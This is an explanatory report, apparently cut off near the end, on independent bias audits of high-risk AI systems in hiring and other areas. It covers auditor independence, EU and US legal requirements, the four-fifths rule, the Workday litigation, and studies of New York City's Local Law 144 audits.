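# Independent Bias Audits of High-Risk AI Systems: Scope, Frequency and Public Trust

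## What is an independent bias audit of a high-risk AI system?

In an independent bias audit, someone who neither made nor uses an AI system tests whether its results or errors differ between groups of people, and documents the test. Most such audits concern systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment, or whom the police and courts treat as a risk.

For example, Barcelona Activa, the city council's public employment service, uses a commercial platform called TalentClue to search for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. The company that supplies the platform is the vendor, and Barcelona Activa is the deployer, the organisation that uses the product for real decisions. The system assesses job seekers, who have no dealings with the vendor and may never learn that software contributed to a rejection. The vendor, Barcelona Activa, a regulator, a hired firm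 or a university group could each audit this arrangement. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports an independent audit that drew on five years of records of actual decisions. It found that Barcelona Activa had only limited access to the platform's matching logic and the vendor's evaluation information, so it could not easily check the tool on its own.

Social scientists began testing employers for discrimination before hiring software existed. They send out applications that match in everything except, say, a name that suggests a race or sex, and count the replies. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes audits of hiring software as part of this tradition of "correspondence" testing. Outside studies of deployed algorithms later brought the idea to public attention. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed a score that the company Northpointe sold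 for predicting reoffending, and found that it falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published their audit of commercial face analysis. Academic work multiplied after that. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) collected 341 papers on AI audits from computing conferences and related venues between 2018 and 2022.

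### Who the auditor is

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applies the usual auditing terms from other industries to AI. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer examines its supplier's product or hires someone to do so, typically to check that the supplier has kept to the contract. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body takes on the specific task of examining the product, usually against standards set beforehand. In Barcelona, a check by the vendor would be first-party, and a check by Barcelona Activa of the platform it buys would be second-party.

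A consultancy paid by the organisation it audits (the auditee) can carry four different labels for the same job, because sources classify paid auditors differently. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field by Sasha Costanza-Chock and colleagues, classes any contractor of the auditee as a second party and only someone with no contractual tie as a third party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) makes much the same distinction. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) reserves "third-party" for researchers who work without the auditee's knowledge or approval.

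| Source | Outside firm that the auditee hires | Researcher or journalist with no contract |
|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues | third-party | third-party oversight, by convention not an "audit" |
| *Who Audits the Auditors?* | second-party | third-party |
| Birhane and colleagues | internal | external |
| Farley and Lansang | external | third-party |

For bias audits, the auditor's stake in the result is a more useful test of independence than whether a contract exists. On this definition, a third-party auditor neither built nor uses the system and has no stake in the result beyond any fee. Paid auditors can qualify, which matters because somebody generally has to pay for an audit that the law requires. The definition still excludes some audits that have been called third-party. pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, paid for an audit of its own code and promoted it as "third-party".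 *Who Audits the Auditors?* recounts that members of the conference that accepted the resulting paper objected in an open letter because the company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. It is arguable whether the funding alone disqualifies the audit, but the co-authorship does, because employees have a stake in how their employer's product is judged.

### Audits and their neighbours

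An audit compares how a system behaves with a stated expectation of how it should behave. Birhane and colleagues divide the work into four stages. For a tool that shortlists job applicants, the auditor first decides which harm to look for and who might suffer it, such as women whom the tool passes over for technical jobs. The auditor then chooses a standard, which may be as loose as a published set of principles or as exact as a numerical threshold. Third, the auditor measures the tool's behaviour against that standard, and finally reports the result to the auditee, a regulator or the public.

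Engineers test a model while they build it, and those tests may cover bias, but Birhane and colleagues consider the work an audit only if the people doing it are operationally distinct from the team that engineered the system. Auditors can still be employees of the same company. Amazon's internal review of an experimental recruiting tool is the best-known example of what such a check can achieve. The tool had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", and Amazon abandoned it. The public learned of this from the press in 2018. Internal, or first-party, auditors see more of a system than outsiders do, but their employers seldom publish what they find.

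An impact assessment is broader and looser than an audit. It covers what a planned system might do to the people it affects and the trade-offs of releasing it. Raji and colleagues observe that the organisation responsible for the system usually carries it out. An impact assessment need not end in a verdict. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) treats this as a dividing line between the two, because an effective external audit must determine an outcome, such as a pass or a fail, that other people can act on.

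Certification is a declaration that a system meets a standard. An audit may supply the evidence for a certificate, but it can also end in an adverse finding and no certificate. The value of the declaration depends on how precise the standard is. Raji and colleagues point to environmental and social ratings of companies, where what is being audited is so vague that a certificate risks becoming "cheap talk". A "certified fair" label would have the same weakness if nobody could say which groups, measure and use it covered.

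### What makes a system high-risk

The European Union's AI Act has two routes to the label, which the German regulator sets out in the Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*. One runs through product safety: it catches AI in goods such as machinery, toys and medical devices where EU law already demands a third-party conformity assessment, a check before sale that the product meets its legal requirements. The other route, far more important for bias, runs through use. The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists eight areas:

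- biometrics, including remote identification and emotion recognition
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training, from admissions to the monitoring of exams
- employment, including tools to "analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates"
- essential services, among them welfare benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, and emergency calls
- law enforcement
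- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Within each area, the annex applies the label to specific purposes, so the same model may be high-risk when it sorts CVs but not when it drafts advertising copy. It also makes exceptions. For example, the entry on credit scoring excludes software that detects financial fraud. A provider may also conclude that its listed system is not high-risk, but it must then document that assessment before sale and register the system. Under Article 6 of the Act, as reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers cannot reach this conclusion about a listed system that profiles people. Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including their performance at work, and it is hard to see how a tool that scores individual candidates could avoid it.

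American law has no single counterpart to this list. Legislators there tend to use the term "consequential decisions" for those that materially affect whether, or on what terms, a person gets something important such as a job, a loan, housing, schooling or medical care. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, quoted by Farley and Lansang, describes a related idea, "sensitive domains", in which a system can do material harm to people's rights. Examples include health, employment, education, criminal justice and personal finance, and a domain can be sensitive whether or not any existing law governs it. The European and American approaches overlap on most of the decisions that bias auditors care about. They differ on systems such as power grid control software, which is on the EU's list because a failure would be dangerous, though it raises few questions about the treatment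 of groups.

### What an auditor can examine

A bias audit can examine four things: the data a system learned from, the algorithm that turns data into outputs, the outputs themselves, and the setting in which people use the system. Farley and Lansang use three components (data, model and deployment). Splitting the model into algorithm and outputs is useful because auditing each requires different access. An outsider can often test outputs by feeding a system invented cases, but can usually examine the algorithm only with the vendor's cooperation.

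Farley and Lansang illustrate the connections with a hypothetical insurer that uses AI to set premiums. After customers complain of high prices, the auditor submits made-up applications and finds that people in certain parts of town consistently receive higher quotes. This audit of outputs alone establishes a pattern but not its cause. With access to the insurer's systems and development practices, the auditor then traces the pattern to old data, from a time when those districts had unusually many young drivers and therefore more accidents. An auditor who had looked only at the data might have noticed that it was out of date but not known whether this affected premiums.

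The place of use is the easiest of the four to leave out. A shortlist is one step in a longer process. People decide which vacancies to advertise and how to word a search, staff may overrule the software, and the employer chooses from whoever is left. A tool could pass every test in isolation while the process around it continued to disadvantage the same group. The Barcelona audit covered the whole pipeline for this reason. *Applied and Filtered* points out that New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, does not extend to the wider process.

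### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a legally protected trait, such as sex or race. Disparate impact, which US agencies also call adverse impact, occurs when a rule or tool that applies equally to everyone still disadvantages a protected group, meaning people who share such a trait. Bias audits mostly look for disparate impact. Software that never receives an applicant's race can still produce it, for instance by rewarding an address or an unbroken work history that is more common in one group than in another.

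The standard measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the system selects or passes on to the next stage. Suppose a tool shortlists 60 of 200 white applicants and 21 of 100 Black applicants. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.7.

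The four-fifths rule is a test of whether a ratio of 0.7 is low enough to be a concern. Under this rule, set out in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, US federal enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact (US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). The tool in the example falls below that threshold. To reach it, the tool would have had to shortlist 24 Black applicants, three more than it did.

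Three applicants is a small margin, and under the guidelines a ratio below 0.8 may not amount to adverse impact where the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. With 300 applicants, by a conventional test, a gap at least this wide would occur about one time in ten even if the tool favoured neither group, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. With the same rates among 3,000 applicants, it would be significant. The guidelines also say that a ratio above 0.8 may still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms. For example, if a tool selected 3,000 of 10,000 men and 2,550 of 10,000 women, the ratio would be 0.85, but chance could hardly explain the difference.

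The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for deciding where to look harder, not the legal test of discrimination. Under the guidelines, an employer can defend a selection procedure that has a clear adverse impact by validating it, for example with data showing that its scores predict important elements of job performance. The impact ratio can't show whether a procedure is valid, because it compares the share of each group that got through and ignores how well suited those people were. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group but do not apply to federal duties concerning age or disability. They also start with the whole selection process, whereas an audit of a single piece of software starts with one component. If the whole process shows no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually expect an employer to evaluate each component.

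The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (May 2023) discussed how existing law on adverse impact may apply to selection tools that use AI. The official standing of the guidelines has since weakened. In June 2026 the Department of Justice concluded that their approach to disparate impact and validation is inconsistent with Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations, effective 31 July. The law firm NT Lakis considers the practical consequences of that change for private employers limited. The EEOC also plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and entry into force for January 2027, according to National Law Review. The same article quotes the EEOC as saying that this would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply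 the guidelines, which the EEOC adopted with three other federal bodies. Rescission would also leave in place the disparate impact provision in Title VII itself, which only Congress can repeal.

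## Where does the law require an outside auditor?

Most laws on high-risk AI require the company that makes or uses a system to check it and keep records. They involve outsiders only for a few kinds of system or after a complaint. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires an independent audit, is an exception.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment before its provider (roughly, the vendor) sells it in the EU. Under Article 43, the provider carries out this assessment itself in seven of the eight areas of Annex III, all except biometrics.

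The Act calls this procedure internal control. The vendor of a CV-ranking tool, for instance, checks that its own quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then checks its technical documentation against the rules on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and so on. Finally, it confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation. If the vendor is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The rules on data require the vendor to look for bias, but the vendor itself decides whether its search was thorough enough.

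Biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess conformity. This depends on harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that has applied the relevant standards in full can choose between internal control and a notified body. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must generally use a notified body. When the police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

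AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, is assessed under the product's own safety law, which does not always require an outside auditor. Some of these laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Manufacturers keep that option when they add AI to a product, provided they also apply standards or official specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

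| System | Who assesses it before sale | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, welfare and other Annex III uses outside biometrics | the provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system, standards applied in full | the provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system, standards missing or partly applied | a notified body, or a public authority for police and migration uses | 2 December 2027 |
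| AI in regulated products | whoever the product's safety law requires | 2 August 2028 |

Even a notified body's assessment differs somewhat from a bias audit. It covers all of the Act's requirements for the system, not only those on bias, and the Act does not require anyone to publish selection rates by group.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Before first using a listed system, the deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups are likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if things go wrong. The deployer must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. This makes the deployer consider the setting where the system will be used, which the vendor's assessment can easily miss. But the deployer writes the assessment itself and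 doesn't have to measure how the system has treated different groups.

The duty is also limited to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. Barcelona Activa, as a public body, would have to carry out such an assessment for a high-risk shortlisting tool, but an ordinary private employer using the same tool would not.

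Outside scrutiny can come later under Article 77, which lets public bodies that enforce equality law obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority. If the documentation is not enough to tell whether that law has been broken, they can ask the authority to organise technical testing. For most hiring tools, this is the closest the Act comes to a compulsory outside bias audit, and it depends on an equality body having a reason to request it.

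### What the Digital Omnibus changed

None of the Annex III duties on providers and deployers apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Legislators said the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline.

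The new dates matter more because a high-risk system that reaches the market before the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model, so a vendor that sells the first copy of a CV-sorting tool in November 2027 can go on selling the same design for years without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but private employers' tools have no final date. Software updates should eventually bring many of these tools under the Act, though vendors will have a reason to argue that an update was not significant.

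The Omnibus simplified the fundamental rights impact assessment. Deployers can reuse parts of the data protection assessment that EU privacy law may already require of them, and the EU's AI Office is to supply a questionnaire template. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the Act's ordinary product route. The Commission will instead add AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.

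Auditors often need sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin or health, to compare groups, but EU privacy law restricts its use. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union has now extended this permission to deployers, and to providers of other AI systems, while stating that it creates no obligation for them to test. This should make bias testing easier, but one condition is that other parties do not receive or access the data. A strict reading would stop a vendor from sending the records to an independent auditor. It is less clear whether an auditor working under contract on the vendor's own computers counts as another party.

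### What American states require

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate but does not require audits. States have filled some of the gap, mostly through duties to inform people and liability for discriminatory results.

Colorado came closest to a general law on high-risk AI. Its 2024 act would have required developers and deployers to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to complete impact assessments, but they could have done these themselves, without an outside auditor. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April during a legal challenge. Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May, so the 2024 act never took effect.

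The replacement law drops the impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Under the new law, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must tell deployers about a tool's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. Deployers must notify people when they use such a tool. After an adverse decision, deployers have 30 days to explain the tool's role in plain language, and the person can ask for a human to reconsider. Developers and deployers must both keep records showing their compliance for at least three years. The summary mentions no bias audit, internal or external.

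These duties start on 1 January 2027, so neither version of the law applies to Colorado employers in December 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a pending lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the start date.

Illinois, New Jersey and California regulate AI in employment through their civil rights laws, but none of them requires employers to hire an outside bias auditor. Since January 2026 the Illinois Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. The Act also forbids using zip codes as a proxy for such a group, and requires employers to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in these decisions. New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted rules in December 2025 on disparate impact under the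 state's Law Against Discrimination, and these cover automated hiring tools. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated decision systems and require employers to keep related records for four years.

Illinois now requires a different kind of outside audit. In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed a law requiring major developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to have independent audits every year. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes it as a law on the safety and transparency of advanced systems. It does not target vendors of ordinary CV-screening software. California's two new laws from September, covered in the same article, concern the standing and standards of auditors.

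Federal action has put pressure on these state laws but has not replaced them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Goodwin lists the administration's efforts to preempt state laws, or override them with federal law, among the concerns behind Colorado's retreat, but the Colorado legislature made that change itself. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and in September 2026 California's governor was still calling on the federal government to pass national rules.

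Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that an April 2025 executive order directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact theory to enforce civil rights laws. The EEOC's guidance on adverse impact from AI selection tools has also been deleted. An employer whose software disadvantages a protected group is therefore less likely to face federal enforcement than it was in 2023, although rejected applicants can still sue.

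### Britain's voluntary approach

The United Kingdom has no general law requiring bias audits of high-risk AI. Its government wants companies to buy AI assurance services, such as audits, testing and certification, by choice, and is trying to make those services good enough that they will. A government roadmap of September 2025 proposed starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for assurance professionals, along with an £11 million innovation fund.

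Public bodies get somewhat firmer advice. The government's 2026 toolkit for managing AI risks in the public sector recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team". Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, object that the toolkit does not specify how independent those people must be. A colleague from another team in the same organisation might therefore qualify.

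British public bodies can breach equality law by failing to check an AI system for bias. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition, partly because the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect equality between groups. The force had never satisfied itself, through its own checks or independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The court did not need to find that the software was biased. The duty gives public bodies a legal reason to test such systems, but they can do the testing themselves, and the duty does not apply to most private employers.

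### Lawsuits as a reason to audit

The leading American case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that many employers use to manage hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday rather than the employers in February 2023, after more than 100 rejections from jobs for which he said he was qualified. Workday argued that it only supplied software and was not an employment agency. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, but she let the disparate impact claims continue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

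Mobley had no access to the algorithm at that point, so he relied on what he could see from outside. Some rejections had arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his application. The judge found his claim plausible based on the timing, the large number of rejections, and his allegation that Workday had trained its systems on biased data. That is a low bar, since at this stage a court asks only whether the allegations, if true, could support a case.

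In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which lets other applicants join. She later included people whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product that Workday acquired in 2024. Workday then argued, according to HR Dive, that federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no right to sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts had held the same, but the judge disagreed.

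In June 2026, the judge also allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its headquarters in the state (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). In July, she refused to let Workday appeal the age question before the rest of the case is over (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). By then, more than three years after Mobley sued, no court had decided whether the software discriminates.

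The case still gives vendors and employers a reason to test. A vendor can no longer assume that only its customers will face a claim, and a company that finds a disparity early can correct it before thousands of applicants have a grievance. California's regulations strengthen this incentive by making evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to discrimination claims over automated systems and to the employer's defence. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found, and how the employer responded. Testing does not guarantee protection, and an employer that found a large disparity and carried on regardless might be worse off for having tested. The regulations do not require an outsider to do the testing, although a court may well find an independent test more convincing.

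Litigation also gives companies a reason to keep their tests secret. In May 2026 Mobley's side asked for Workday's bias-testing data and lost. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that the court found the data protected by attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential. The court reasoned that Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the tests were done for legal advice, and Workday had not given the data to a regulator. Workday had told the public in an "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias, but the court ruled that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege.

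The court ordered Workday to give the plaintiffs reports it had compiled on the demographics of its own workforce, because Workday uses the same AI tools as its customers. According to PYMNTS's summary of an analysis by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, Workday also had to hand over the historical data underlying its bias audits. But the court refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to obtain that data on demand.

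Maatman and colleagues, who write for employers' lawyers, recommend that companies run bias tests under the direction of counsel so that the results stay privileged. This is sensible advice for a company, but it means that the threat of a lawsuit can lead to careful testing that no applicant, customer or researcher ever sees. If a company wants credit for its testing in court, as California's regulations allow, it will probably have to disclose that testing, because courts do not generally let a party rely on evidence while withholding it from the other side. Companies are therefore likely to disclose good results and withhold bad ones.

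If the law required companies to audit their systems and publish the results or give them to a regulator, they could hardly treat those results as confidential legal advice. A mandate would also spare applicants from guessing whether a system is biased. Few people who receive an automatic rejection will apply for 100 jobs, record the time of each reply as evidence and find a lawyer.

### Cost and immature standards

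Opponents of mandates point first to cost. In explaining the Omnibus, the European Union conceded that delays to standards and national frameworks had caused "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected", even though its rules mostly let providers assess themselves. Outside auditors would add fees and staff time, which would burden small vendors most. Legislators can reduce this burden by exempting small companies or simplifying their paperwork, as the EU has done for technical documentation. They could also make the vendor responsible for the audit, so that hundreds of employers do not each pay to test the same product. However, an audit of data pooled across employers could miss a problem at one of them.

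The lack of agreed standards is a more serious objection. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil rights and technology advocacy group, acknowledges that it is hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. It is also hard to predict how people will use a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. A mandate that came too early could create a market for cheap certificates. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) complains that the state's frontier law describes a profession "that does not exist". The EU has a milder version of the same problem. Notified bodies that already work under product safety laws have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, and many of them may assess AI in the meantime.

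The Center for Democracy and Technology replies that outside assessment could still reduce conflicts of interest and add expertise that an internal team lacks. Whether it reduces conflicts of interest depends on who pays the auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander observe that the audited organization pays for most third-party audits of algorithms today, and a mandate that lets companies choose their own auditor would not change that.

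The objection about standards is also weaker for bias in hiring than for the catastrophic risks of frontier models. There is no agreed way to measure whether a frontier model might help cause a disaster, but selection rates are simple to calculate, and American employers have long used the four-fifths rule to compare them. It is still unsettled which result should count as a failure, and what to do when employers do not know applicants' race or disability. These gaps are a good reason not to require a pass-or-fail certificate yet, but a much weaker reason not to require companies to publish independently calculated rates.

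## What have New York City's compulsory audits shown?

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two postponements. Employers and vendors have since published selection rates by race and sex that outsiders would have struggled to obtain before. But these figures are a poor guide to hiring tools in general, because very few employers have published any, and most of the audits are missing data on the race or sex of some applicants.

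### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion. The rules published with the statute in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) require an audit only if an employer uses the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that someone reached by other means. An employer that treats a ranking as one of several equal factors needs no audit. A recruiter who searches a database for people to invite to apply does not need one either, because the law protects only those who have already applied for a specific job.

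DCWP's first draft of the rules, in September 2022, also covered tools that employers use to "modify" a human conclusion. The final version dropped that word. Groves and colleagues (2024) studied the public comments on the drafts. According to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), their study found that industry lobbying shaped the definition of a covered tool and contributed to the law's focus on race and sex, which leaves out age, disability and pregnancy.

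Other revisions made the rules stricter. The first draft accepted any auditor that had not used or developed the tool, although in its own example the vendor conducted the audit. The final rules also exclude anyone who helped distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. This rules out a vendor's employees, such as the pymetrics staff who co-wrote the audit of their own company's code. But DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors, and employers and vendors can choose their own. The vendor may arrange the audit, but the employer is responsible for making sure it happens.

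For a tool that selects people, the auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, a full audit has 23 ratios. For a tool that scores people, the auditor uses a "scoring rate" instead of the selection rate. This is the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor can omit the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still report the group's size and rate.

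The audit data should come from real use of the tool by one or more employers. If there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, auditors can use "test data", which the rules define as any other data. DCWP has set no standard for statistical significance or test data.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio that a tool must meet. The rules include an invented audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which white applicants have a ratio of 0.58 and Asian women 0.33. An employer could publish those results and keep using the tool without breaking the law. The City of New York's 2023 guidance states that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit, but that discrimination law still applies. Low ratios could therefore lead to a separate discrimination claim.

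Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website. The summary must include the audit's date, the source of the data, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose race or sex the auditor did not know. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and list the characteristics that the tool assesses. A general notice on the website is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

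A first violation costs up to $500, and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation, and so is a failure to notify a candidate.

### Null compliance

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 students at Cornell University searched for these audits as job seekers would. They had up to 30 minutes to check each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 391 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

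The 95% of employers with no audit on their websites were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer might not use any such software. It might use a ranking tool but have decided that its recruiters give more weight to experience. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit it prefers not to publish. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where the public cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Two employers could use the same product for similar jobs and reach opposite conclusions about whether the law applies, and the law gives job seekers no formal way to challenge either conclusion.

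The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. The law had changed that employer's behaviour in a way that a count of published audits would not show. Another employer had posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

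Employers have a financial reason to read the definition narrowly. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, although the law leaves unclear whether violations accumulate by tool, applicant or vacancy. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published disparity would help the plaintiff. Lawyers who advise clients to keep bias tests privileged have the same risk in mind. Some employers may well decide that a fine would be cheaper than a lawsuit.

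There is some evidence that employers have withheld bad results. Excluding duplicates, the 18 reports came to 13, and only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories, though the employer may have stopped using the tool. Auditors' recollections are weaker evidence than the unpublished audits would be, but they fit the published record well enough to make selective publication likely.

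Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the regulator before they start using a covered tool. This would make it harder to withhold an unfavorable audit, but an employer that believed the law didn't cover its tool would still have nothing to register. Ending null compliance would also require employers to declare the tools they have decided not to audit and explain why.

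### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues tried to find every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. DCWP keeps no public collection of audits, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and job separately. The reports came from 31 employers and vendors, and 11 auditors did the audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit, while an industry survey found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law.

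In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. In the Cornell study, nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were that low, but this is a share of individual ratios, not of audits. If each of the 23 ratios in a full audit had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of audits would have at least one low ratio. This comparison is rough because real ratios are not independent and the samples differ. Still, it shows why one low ratio among 23 is weak evidence against a tool, especially when the group concerned is small.

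All of the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex, and none came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool favoured white applicants over a non-white group by enough to breach the four-fifths rule. The other 59% had no clear pattern.

#### Invented, pooled and repeated data

Three-quarters of the reports used data from real hiring, and 16% used test data. For the remaining 9%, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which kind was used. Some test data had no apparent connection to how the tool behaves. One auditor, for instance, generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores give every group about the same chance of passing whatever the real tool does, so this audit could not have detected bias.

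Real data can mislead too when an auditor pools it across employers. Suppose a tool shortlists 300 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women at a large employer, but 30 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women at a small one. The ratio for women is 0.5 at the small employer but 0.95 in the pooled data, and both employers could post the pooled audit. The rules generally require an employer that already uses the tool to contribute its own data to the pool, but they set no minimum share and don't require the employers to be hiring for similar jobs. Readers of the published audits often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted them.

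JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that appear to share some underlying results. Gerchick and colleagues call these "silent duplicates" because nothing in the reports explains the repetition. Pooled data could be a legitimate reason, but a job seeker who found the same good result at two companies might take it for two separate findings. DCI Consulting Group conducted all the audits that contained silent duplicates.

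The auditors calculated impact ratios in different ways. Under the city's rules, no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. Most of these were also DCI audits of HireVue tools, in which the method of combining data sometimes meant that the comparison group was not the most selected group. In another case, the auditor seems to have excluded groups that made up less than 2% of the data when choosing the comparison group, but still reported a ratio for one of them.

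Audits of scoring tools compare how often each group scores above the median, which can hide disparities in who gets selected. Men and women might be equally likely to score above the median even though men hold nearly all of the top tenth of scores. An employer that interviews only the top tenth would then reject almost every woman, but its audit would report a ratio close to 1. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting disparities across the whole range of scores.

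#### Repeat audits

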